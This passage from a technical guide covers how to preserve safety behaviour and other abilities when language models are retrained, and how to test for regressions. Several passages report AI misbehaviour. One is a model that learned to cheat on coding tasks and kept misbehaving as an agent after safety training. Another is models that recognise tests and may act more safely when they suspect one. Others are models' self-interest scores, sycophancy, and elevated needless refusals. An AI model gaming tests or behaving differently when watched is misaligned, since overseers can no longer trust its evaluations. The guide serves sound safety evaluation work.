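| Dark experience replay | Replays stored examples and matches the safe model's raw scores on them | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
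| Refresh learning | Replays stored examples, with a brief unlearning step before each update | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of each update that would increase the loss on stored examples | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | Matches the safe model's internal activity on the customer's data | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
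| EWC | Penalises changes to important weights | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| MagMax | Merges weights, keeping the larger change to each one | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

The three methods with stored safety examples kept harmful answers below 2 per cent in every task, and usually weakened the new skill only slightly. EWC did badly on both safety and the new skill after training on code. Merging was much better than no protection but clearly worse than replay.

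The 66 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning is unusually high. Qi and colleagues found that 3.3 per cent of answers were harmful after they trained Meta's chat version of Llama 2 on school mathematics. Alssum and colleagues' brief refusal training was probably easier to undo than Meta's, so their ranking of the methods is more informative than their absolute rates.

The researchers then replaced 10 per cent of the customer's data with harmful requests and answers that complied with them. After ordinary fine-tuning, between 76.7 and 86.9 per cent of answers were harmful, depending on the task. The rate was 1.7 to 5.9 per cent with dark experience replay, and 5.8 to 7.2 per cent when safety examples were mixed into the training data. A-GEM did worse than before, at 6.8 to 16.6 per cent, probably because the customer's data now directly contradicted the safety examples.

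In the mathematics task, dark experience replay kept harmful answers to 4.8 per cent even when the harmful share of the training data rose to 30 per cent, compared with 84.8 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. Learning without forgetting failed when 20 per cent of the data was harmful, giving harmful answers 55.6 per cent of the time. Its published rates for 10 per cent harmful data are identical to those for harmless data in all three tasks, which may be a copying error.

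Dark experience replay also reduced harmful answers in other models fine-tuned on mathematics, from 83.7 to 7.1 per cent in Mistral 7B and from 78.8 to 4.0 per cent in Gemma 2B. But in the tests with 10 per cent harmful data, Llama 2 with dark experience replay refused 8.9 to 16.1 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

The side effects can be far greater when the model learns from supplied refusals instead of the original model's outputs. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on code, German summaries and science questions in succession, with 500 replay examples in each round. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered and the percentage of harmless but difficult requests that it refused.

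| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: needless refusals | Llama 3: harmful answers | Llama 3: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Replay of supplied answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Matching the original's outputs on the replay examples | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

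Matching the original outputs kept each model close to its original behaviour, which was a poor result for Mistral because it had already answered half of the harmful requests. Training on supplied answers made Mistral much safer but also made it refuse two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Scores on the three new tasks were similar whichever method the researchers used, so an engineer who checked only those scores would not have noticed these effects.

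The mix of replay examples affects this balance. In two further Mistral runs that used both methods, the researchers raised the share of harmless requests in the mix from 30 to 50 per cent. Needless refusals fell by 11 to 15 points, and harmful answers rose by 1 to 6 points.

### Constraints that rarely come up

Replay directly protects only the behaviour that its examples represent, and a random sample may contain no examples of a rare constraint. Suppose a weapon's image classifier learned to recognise ambulances, which appear in one of every 100,000 training images. If an engineer replays 1,000 randomly chosen training images while retraining the classifier for desert scenes, the chance that any of them shows an ambulance is about 1 per cent. Replaying text that a model generates has the same limitation. A chatbot that writes web documents when given only an opening marker will probably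 produce few refusals of dangerous requests.

Each important constraint therefore needs its own examples, covering cases where it applies and similar cases where it does not. The weapon's classifier needs pictures of ambulances and of trucks that resemble them, so that it does not learn to label every truck an ambulance. For a language model, an engineer can put suitable requests to the original model and keep the correct answers as training examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado selected replay requests that the original model answered correctly, but they trained on answers from an existing dataset.

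A small number of examples may be enough. When Alssum and colleagues cut the safety examples from 250 to 50 in the mathematics task with 10 per cent harmful data, the rate of harmful answers rose only from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent. But all of those examples were about refusing harmful requests in general, so 50 may not be enough for a narrow rule with many exceptions.

### Choosing a method

Replay with dedicated examples for each constraint is the best-supported method, and almost everyone can use some form of it. Customers of a fine-tuning service usually can't add a KL penalty or merge weights, but they can include saved answers from the original model in the data they upload. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on such answers worked nearly as well as a KL penalty.

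| What the organisation has | Where to start | What else to try | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original training data | Replay 1 to 5 per cent of it, plus examples chosen for each constraint | Add a KL penalty, or use EWC if the old data must go | Storage and privacy; random samples miss rare constraints |
| Only the model and its weights | Save the original model's answers to varied instructions and to requests that test each constraint, then replay them with a KL penalty | Merge the old and new weights, testing several shares | Preserves the original model's faults; merging sometimes helps little |
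| Only a provider's fine-tuning service | Mix the original model's saved answers, including correct refusals, into the uploaded data | Ask what protection the provider applies, and lower the learning rate if the service allows it | Little control over λ except through the number of examples; the provider's filters may reject harmful requests even when the answers are refusals |

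## Choosing the learning rate and the kind of training

An engineer can also reduce forgetting without replay or penalties, by using smaller training steps or changing where the training answers come from. Researchers disagree about which matters more. Some argue that ordinary fine-tuning damages old abilities because it uses answers from people or other models, and that a model trained on its own answers keeps them. Others have found that much of this difference disappears when ordinary fine-tuning uses gentler settings, such as smaller training steps, which usually costs less than training the model on its own answers.

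### Why a model's own answers might do less damage

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. It is usually off-policy, meaning that the model being trained did not write those answers. Most reinforcement learning for language models is on-policy. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

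Suppose a model sometimes answers a question with A, which is wrong, and sometimes with B or C, which are both right. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already gives, so in the ideal case it removes A and keeps B and C in the same proportion to each other. But if every training example happens to use C, supervised fine-tuning removes B as well.

| | Original model | After ideal reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning on C |
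|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (wrong) | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer B (right) | 30% | 75% | 0% |
| Answer C (right) | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.92 | 2.30 |

Both kinds of training make the model answer correctly every time, but supervised fine-tuning changes it more. The KL divergence here is the sum of p_new × log(p_new ÷ p_old) over the answers. Unlike the penalty in the previous section, it weights each answer by its new probability.

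*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, of all models that are always right, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model keeps the right answers in their original proportions. It also proves that, under conditions neural networks do not generally meet, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong score converges to the solution closest to the original model that the model can represent.

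The formula for interference in the first section also suggests that training on a model's own answers does less damage, because the formula includes the prediction gap, which is small when the model would probably have given the training answer anyway. But this does not fully explain why a small change on the new task should protect unrelated abilities, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the mechanism.

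### The case for on-policy training

In their main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new skill and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, old abilities barely changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning consistently caused some loss of old abilities, and in mathematics the loss was sharp even when the new skill improved only slightly.

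They then looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. They took a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and to label handwritten digits as odd or even, and trained it further on the digits alone. The KL divergence between the original and retrained networks on the digits accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much they forgot about clothes. The equivalent figure for the language models was 71 per cent. Measures of how far the small network's weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent. The distance that weights move, which appears in Ung and colleagues' formula, may set a limit on the damage, but it seems to predict the actual amount poorly.

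The experiment with the small network also showed that supervised training can cause very little forgetting. Several labels counted as correct for each digit, so the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's existing probabilities. Supervised training on those labels preserved more of the network's earlier behaviour than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that forgetting depends mainly on how far the training answers move a model from its original behaviour, and that on-policy training is one way to limit that change.

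Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap in larger models. They trained each model on one of three tasks (following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle), then tested it on the other two, on harder mathematics and on two sets of safety questions. The examples for supervised fine-tuning came from a model with 70 billion weights. The table shows the points gained on the new task and the average points lost on the other tests, where a negative loss is an improvement.

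| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion: instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion: general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion: arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion: instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion: general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
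| Qwen, 7 billion: arithmetic puzzle | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The puzzle results may exaggerate the difference. Joshi and colleagues point out that the published examples for that task contain no reasoning, so supervised fine-tuning may have taught the models to answer without working anything out.

The model's own answers need to be fairly recent. Chen and colleagues had the original model answer every question, then trained it on the correct answers for two epochs. It still forgot a great deal. When they collected new answers from the model at the start of each epoch, it forgot little or nothing and learned the new task about as well as it did from the larger model's answers, or better. An organisation could do this with ordinary fine-tuning software if it can check which answers are correct.

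Reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, it caused forgetting when the new task was very different from anything the model already did. It also preserves only behaviour that does not lower the score. For example, the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users involved a new reward based on their ratings.

### Turning examples into on-policy training

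Many organisations have example answers but no automatic way to score new ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a method for them called self-distillation fine-tuning:

1. The model answers a training question without seeing the example answer.
2. A copy of the model receives the question and the example, then calculates its own probabilities for each next token of the model's answer.
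3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.
4. The copy's weights slowly follow the model's, so that it improves too.

The copy is a good teacher because it can use the example without imitating it word for word. On the tool-use task, a seven-billion-weight Qwen model solved 42 per cent of the problems without an example and all of them with one. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 when it had the example, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning.

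Before training, this model averaged 65.5 on six tests of older abilities. After training on science questions, it averaged 53.4 with supervised fine-tuning and 64.5 with self-distillation. Self-distillation also scored four points higher on the science questions. The results for tool use and medical questions followed the same pattern.

Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a three-billion-weight model, which was not good enough at learning from examples in its prompt. It also worked poorly for making large changes in how a model writes, such as teaching it to set out its reasoning.

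### The same comparisons with gentler settings

In the self-distillation experiments, the researchers tried several settings for each method and kept the model that did best on the new task. This is normal practice, but it doesn't account for forgetting, so Joshi and colleagues repeated some of the experiments and measured retention for every setting.

In the tool-use comparison from the first section, the gentler setting had a learning rate of 0.00001 and 16 examples per step, and the harsher one had 0.00005 and 64. The test contained only 97 problems, so the gentler setting's shortfall of 1.03 points amounts to one problem. The score for following instructions was 73.3 before training, 69.9 with the gentler setting and 40.1 with the harsher one.

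They also repeated the general-knowledge experiment by Chen and colleagues on two Llama models.

| Training | 8 billion weights: new task | 8 billion weights: older abilities | 1 billion weights: new task | 1 billion weights: older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, original settings | +9.3 | −33.0 | +4.3 | −24.0 |
| Supervised, gentler settings | +12.1 | +0.6 | +6.2 | −2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | +12.0 | −1.2 | +8.7 | −0.1 |

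Supervised fine-tuning with gentler settings did as well as reinforcement learning in the larger model and almost as well in the smaller one. The "original settings" for the larger model are slightly uncertain, because the learning rate is 0.000005 in the paper but ten times higher in the published training script. Joshi and colleagues used the script's rate and reproduced the severe forgetting.

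Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate, training on answers that the original model generated once. It reduced forgetting, but the models did not learn the new task as well, even with more epochs. Joshi and colleagues lowered the learning rate and also reduced the number of examples per step from 128 to 16. This gives eight times as many steps in each epoch, which may be why their models could learn the task at a low rate.

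On-policy training still has some advantages. On questions from the US bar exam, the best compromise with self-distillation, an on-policy method, gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 points of older abilities, while the best with supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also worked with a wider range of learning rates before forgetting became severe. But choosing self-distillation's settings by the bar exam score alone raised the gain by 0.1 points and the loss of older abilities by 3.1.

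Joshi and colleagues did not repeat the experiments in *RL's Razor*, whose results are harder to explain by poor settings. That study compared the best trade-offs, and its supervised runs included learning rates as low as 0.00001 with 16 examples per step. However, its language model was smaller, and nobody has run both methods with a full search of settings on the same large model. None of the models trained in these studies had more than 14 billion weights.

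For most organisations, it makes sense to start with supervised fine-tuning at a low learning rate and move to on-policy training, which costs more, only if no setting teaches the new task without an unacceptable loss of earlier behaviour. *Learning without Overwriting (2026)*, a theoretical paper, finds little difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning in learning a single task, so better retention is the main reason to accept the extra cost.

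### Why smaller steps help, and when they do not

The two-weight model in the first section ends up with the same weights at any workable learning rate, so it cannot explain these results. A deep network can solve a new task with many sets of weights, and the learning rate affects which set training reaches. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) report in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that large and small learning rates produce qualitatively different models even when both fit the training data equally well.

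Marek and colleagues trained small English-language models on Spanish at different learning rates until they all reached the same Spanish score. Lower rates caused less forgetting, but halving an already low rate doubled the number of training steps and reduced forgetting only a little more.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, also found that a lower learning rate greatly reduced the damage to general abilities while teaching a specialised subject about as well. Some damage remained, so they also developed a method that weights tokens in the training examples differently in the loss.

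In at least one clear exception, a model lost more of its earlier behaviour at a lower learning rate. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT (2026)*, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model was trained for one epoch on reasoning examples. Its score for following instructions fell from 64.2 to 54.3 per cent at a learning rate of 0.00005, and to 40.5 per cent at 0.00001. It also learned less mathematics at the lower rate. A second epoch at that rate made up much of the shortfall in mathematics but restored hardly any of the instruction following. This model had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, so the result may not apply to the chat models in the other experiments, but it is a reason to test several rates.

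The best number of examples per step is less certain. Joshi and colleagues found that, at low learning rates, models generally learned the new task at least as well with 16 examples per step as with more, and with no additional forgetting. But in Qi and colleagues' 2023 refusal experiments, fewer examples per step generally made refusals weaker, so this setting is also worth testing when refusals need to be protected.

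### Does LoRA forget less?

A neural network stores its weights in large tables. For a table W, LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin tables, B and A. The network then uses

W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1 per cent as many. An engineer can remove the addition at any time and get the original model back exactly. While the addition is in use, though, it can change any behaviour that depends on W, including refusals.

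Many engineers expect LoRA to forget less because it can change the network in fewer ways. The best-known evidence is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), whose title summarises the result. *Finetune Once* (2025) similarly describes LoRA as reducing forgetting and cost but doing worse than full fine-tuning in unfamiliar subjects.

Marek and colleagues got a different result when they trained a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. They ran each method once, both at a learning rate of 0.00001. LoRA often needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so this may have been an unusually bad setting for it. Even so, the experiment shows that a method can learn less without forgetting less.

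LoRA may therefore be worth trying, particularly for an organisation that may want to switch the retraining off later. But its learning rate needs to be tuned separately, and it should be compared with full fine-tuning using models that have learned the new task equally well.

### Setting a forgetting budget

A forgetting budget is the largest loss of old behaviour that an organisation will accept. The engineer trains models with several settings, discards those that exceed the budget, and chooses the remaining model that does best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues compared this rule with choosing the model with the largest difference between gain and average loss, and with choosing by performance on the new task alone. The table gives their results, in points, for supervised fine-tuning of the seven-billion-weight model.

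| Rule | Science: gain | Science: loss | Bar exam: gain | Bar exam: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 2 points | 34.6 | 1.4 | 7.3 | Up to 2 |
| Budget of 3 points | 35.6 | Up to 3 | 7.3 | Up to 3 |
| Largest gain minus loss | 34.6 | 1.4 | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| New task alone | 36.8 | 8.5 | 23.3 | 9.9 |

On the science questions, choosing settings by the new task alone, rather than by gain minus loss, added 2.2 points on the new task but lost another 7.1 points of earlier performance. On the bar exam, choosing by gain minus loss still allowed a large loss, because the model had learned so much law that the difference remained high. A fixed limit on the loss is safer for anything the organisation is not willing to trade for a new skill.

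The limit on forgetting also shows when to change the training method. With a limit of three points, supervised fine-tuning could gain at most 7.3 points on the bar exam, while self-distillation gained 18.5.

Training and testing a model for every possible setting is expensive. Joshi and colleagues' full search covered seven learning rates, from 0.000005 to 0.0001, and three numbers of examples per step, or 21 combinations. They also propose a shorter search:

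1. Start with 16 examples per step and the middle learning rate, 0.00003.
2. If the average loss is more than two points, try the middle of the lower rates. Otherwise, try the middle of the higher ones. Repeat until no rates are left to try.
3. Take the best result so far, by gain minus loss, and try the same rate with 32 examples per step.
4. If that is better, search the rates again with 32 examples. If not, stop.

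On the science questions, the model trained at 0.00003 stayed within the two-point limit, so the next rate to try was 0.00005. The search needed only four models for each task. It found the same setting as the full search for science and tool use, but its setting for the bar exam was 2.72 points worse. An organisation with a strict limit should also apply it in step 3, rejecting any model that exceeds it before comparing the rest.

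Fewer tests can also be enough. The researchers used nine groups of tests for older abilities, and the scores in most of them rose and fell together. They used the science results to pick three groups: general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. These three led to the same choices as all nine for tool use and the bar exam, with both supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation.

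They found no way to entirely avoid testing old abilities. Neither the loss on the new task nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the training runs that caused severe forgetting from those that did not. They did not report trying the KL divergence on the new task, which predicted forgetting well in *RL's Razor*. However, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, which would account for about 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting. A sudden rise in KL divergence may be a good reason to stop and test a model, but a low value is not enough to approve it.

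### What an average can hide

An average loss within the budget can hide a much larger loss, as with the losses by social group that Ung and colleagues found. In the science experiment, the supervised model that lost 1.4 points on average lost 9.0 points on following instructions and gained 5.8 on writing code.

Safety scores can fall in the same way. Joshi and colleagues included a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests. When they trained a 14-billion-weight model on science questions by self-distillation and chose the settings by gain minus loss, its average score fell by only 3.1 points, but its jailbreak score fell from 32.8 to 19.0.

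The measured drop also depends on the type of test. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests where the model had to write its own answer, and by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. A limit on acceptable forgetting that is checked mainly with multiple-choice questions could therefore miss most of the damage.

Even a separate score for each constraint can be misleading if violations are rare. Suppose a hospital's chatbot reveals a patient's records in one of every 10,000 relevant conversations before retraining and one of every 500 afterwards. Its score falls from 99.99 to 99.80 per cent, well within a two-point budget, but the chatbot now breaks the rule 20 times as often. For a constraint like this, the budget should be a maximum rate of violations, and the hospital will need thousands of test conversations to tell whether a retrained model meets it.

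## Testing whether the old behaviour is still there

After retraining a system, a team has to check which earlier behaviour remains. It can do this by running the old and new versions on the same cases and examining those where the results differ. An average score can stay the same while dozens of earlier behaviours disappear, and a test with no failures may have been too small to reveal any.

### The procedure

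Suppose the hospital in the last example retrains its chatbot to book appointments, and wants to know whether it still keeps patients' records private.

1. Write each constraint as a statement that a tester can mark true or false for any reply. "The chatbot protects privacy" is too vague. "Unless the user has logged in as clinical staff, the reply contains nothing from a patient's record" is specific enough.
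2. Collect cases where the constraint applies and similar ones where it does not, then freeze the set. Nobody who prepares training data or chooses settings should see it.
3. Run the old version twice. The results are the baseline, and the difference between the two runs shows how much the score varies when nothing has changed.
4. Set the pass mark: the highest acceptable rate of violations for each constraint, and the number of cases that may get worse. If the team does this before anyone runs the new version, it cannot adjust the limit to fit the result.
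5. Run the new version on the same cases, with the same settings and scoring.
6. Compare the versions case by case, and read every reply that has gone from pass to fail.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls the double run in step 3 a null test. On questions measuring self-interest (whether a model tries to expand its own resources or powers), two runs of the same model with the same settings typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Moving an unchanged model to another server also shifted its score by up to about 3 points, so both versions should run on the same server.

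Kaplan kept only questions whose right answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute. If the answer depended on who had authority, the setting of the question had to make clear who did. For the hospital, each test case would have to show whether the user has logged in as staff or merely claims to be a doctor.

### Equal scores, different failures

Suppose the hospital's frozen set has 1,000 cases, and each version passes 950 of them.

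| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 920 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 20 |

Both versions score 95 per cent, but 30 cases that used to work now fail, and 30 that used to fail now work. If most of the new failures are requests for patients' records and most of the improvements are about appointment times, the new version is much worse at handling records requests, which matter most to the hospital.

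A negative flip is a case that the old version of a system got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea in a study of image classifiers. It compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3 per cent of the test images, but they differed on 10.4 per cent. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one network with the other would introduce errors on 5.2 per cent of the images without changing the overall score.

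One way to reduce negative flips, where the new model misclassifies an image that the old one got right, is to use something like a KL penalty with extra weight on images the old model classified correctly. In one experiment this cut negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent of images and left the error rate almost unchanged. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that flips are most likely when a classifier has to learn additional categories, so a hospital that retrains a tumour-detection system to find fractures as well should expect some.

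Language models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of open models with seven to nine billion weights. The table gives four of its results.

| Update | Test | Change in score, in points | Old right answers | Lost after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | School mathematics | +4.8 | 1,047 | 85 (8.1%) |
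| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Multiple-choice knowledge | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | School mathematics | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Harder mathematics | +1.8 | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |

These percentages are shares of the answers that were previously right, whereas Yan and colleagues divide by all cases. The two methods give similar results in the hospital example (3.2 and 3.0 per cent) but very different ones for Llama's 3,000-question multiple-choice test (29.1 and 9.2 per cent). Anyone who sets a limit on negative flips therefore needs to state which method it uses.

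Some flips from right to wrong are due to chance. If a model answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, then in two runs of the same version, the first will be right and the second wrong 9 per cent of the time. To account for this, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions of Llama each of 2,000 questions ten times. The new version scored 1.6 points higher overall. It was reliably better on 11.0 per cent of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3 per cent. It got worse at physics and better at economics, law and psychology.

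Cacioli then compared a single run of each version. This comparison marked 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them had not reliably changed. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Three answers per question would have been enough for good reliability.

### What a paired test adds

The usual statistical test for such comparisons is McNemar's, which uses only the cases where the versions disagree. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, cases on which both agree carry no information about a difference between them. If b is the number of cases that only the old version passes, and c the number that only the new one passes, the test statistic is

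(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way. When there are few disagreements, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, as for tosses of a fair coin. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) compares two models of Yiddish this way.

For the hospital, b and c are both 30, so the statistic is 1 ÷ 60, or about 0.02. The test gives no sign that either version is better overall. With 60 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 39 to 21 for the difference to be statistically significant.

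But this doesn't show that the new version has kept the old behaviour, because gains in one area can cancel losses in another. The hospital should also run the test separately for each constraint. If privacy cases account for 25 of the losses and only 2 of the gains, the statistic for privacy is 22² ÷ 27, or about 18. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 10,000 tests.

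When a test finds no difference, Kaplan recommends stating how large a difference it could have missed. In the hospital example, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the change in the overall score is −1.3 to +1.3 points, so the hospital can say that the score has probably changed by no more than 1.3 points. This is a weaker claim than "nothing has changed".

For a critical constraint, even one confirmed negative flip may be too many. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that sets a formal limit on the negative flips an update may cause, either zero or a fixed maximum rate.

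### How many cases are enough

Suppose a system breaks a constraint with probability p each time the constraint applies. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest violation rate that a clean test leaves plausible. The answer is very close to

upper bound = 3 ÷ n

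| Trials with no violations | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 221 | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The second row matches the 221 questions that Army veterans wrote for the military study. A test of that size is far too small for the hospital. A chatbot that reveals a record in one of every 500 relevant conversations would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting through 221 of them without a violation. The hospital would need 30,000 conversations without a violation to support a claim of one in 10,000. One violation raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the hospital would need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support a rate of 0.1 per cent.

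A measured rate also has a standard error, which is the typical size of its chance variation:

standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n)

The standard error of a 97 per cent refusal rate on one run of 221 questions is about 1.1 points. FitzGerald and colleagues reported rates of 97.0 per cent before military retraining and 96.7 per cent after it, a difference too small to show a change. Because 0.3 points is less than one question out of 221, the published figures are presumably averages over several runs.

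Comparing two low rates takes even more data. Kaplan calculates a tester would need about 4,000 independent replies from each version for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing misalignment rates of 0.4 and 0.9 per cent. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Kaplan's own set of 35 harmful requests could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

All of these figures assume independent trials. Kaplan asked most questions in six different wordings, and because the answers tended to agree, the variance of a comparison was up to three times as large as for independent questions. Asking 221 questions 14 times each produces more than 3,000 answers but doesn't show that the violation rate is below 0.1 per cent on untested questions. To show that, the hospital needs to test thousands of different situations. If it can't, it should report the bound that its test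 supports.

Repeating a request is still useful, because a model may refuse it once and grant it the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful requests 20 times each, across four temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words). A judge classified each response as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the classification changed at least once for 18 to 28 per cent of the requests. When only responses at the same temperature were compared, it changed for 5 to 12 per cent of requests at temperature zero and 13 to 24 per cent at the highest temperature. Some of the variation at zero came from the judge.

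Larsen suggests sampling one answer per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. This is enough to show what the model usually does. For a constraint, though, testers should count every violation instead of taking the majority result, because a model that refuses nine times out of ten still gives the dangerous answer to one user in ten.

### Scoring errors and leaked cases

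Judge models make mistakes, but if a judge is slightly too strict with both versions, the error largely cancels when the two are compared. When Kaplan's judge scored 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5 per cent of the time, and the judge caused only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability in the comparisons. Adding questions would have improved precision far more than using a better judge.

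The judge's errors do not cancel if retraining changes the kind of reply it has to score. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, for example, the judge had no single-letter answers to score wrongly before the retraining. People should therefore read every reply where the verdict changed, which means 60 cases in the hospital example. They should also read a sample of those where it did not change, since the judge may have missed the same fault both times.

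A frozen test set also becomes misleading if its cases get into the training data, which can easily happen when retraining uses replay. A team that trained the new model on the old model's correct refusals has taught it how to answer those requests, so the team needs to test it on different requests, not just rewordings. Kaplan describes an experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat in coding tasks received further safety training on chat-style requests. Its answers in chat tests then looked fine, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent.

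Choosing settings by the test results is a milder form of leakage, because the chosen model may have scored well on those cases partly by luck. Joshi and colleagues used separate cases for choosing settings and reporting results, except in the tool-use task, where 97 problems were too few to divide. They found that using the same cases for both did not change their general conclusions. That is reassuring for research on training methods, but anyone approving a particular model needs a score from cases that weren't used to choose it.

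### Constraints that nobody listed

The procedure tests only the constraints that someone thought to write down. When Kaplan fine-tuned two models on correct medical advice, refusals of harmful requests fell by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points in Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off. Nobody would teach a model correct medicine in order to reduce its refusals. On 30 per cent of the questions, the retrained Qwen with reasoning on also used up its word allowance at least once before giving an answer, which the original almost never did. A tester who looked only for harmful answers would have missed this problem.

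Adding more subjects and averaging the results does not solve the problem. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan's overall score did not change, although the score for self-interest worsened by about 18 points. Joshi and colleagues found three groups of tests sufficient for choosing settings, but those three are too few for approving a system.

A better way to find unlisted changes is to send both versions a broad sample of real requests and read the replies that differ most. Sheng and Lu looked for an automatic signal of negative flips, such as low confidence or a large KL divergence between the versions. The best signal depended on the task and the update, so these signals can help a reader decide which replies to read first but cannot replace reading them.

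Asking the retrained model the same question several times can also reveal damage, even if the tester doesn't know the right answer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned models often contradicted themselves, on subjects including AI safety, while leading commercial models rarely did.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave well only because it can tell that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use. For a randomly chosen record of each kind, a model would rate the test record as more likely to be a test between 76 and 89 per cent of the time. In each commercial family, the newest model was the best at this.

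It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. But the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation where the correct response might be to refuse, but carried out the task anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on open models' answers. It also cites evidence that what models learn about tests in training may make them act more safely without any such remark, which would be harder to detect.

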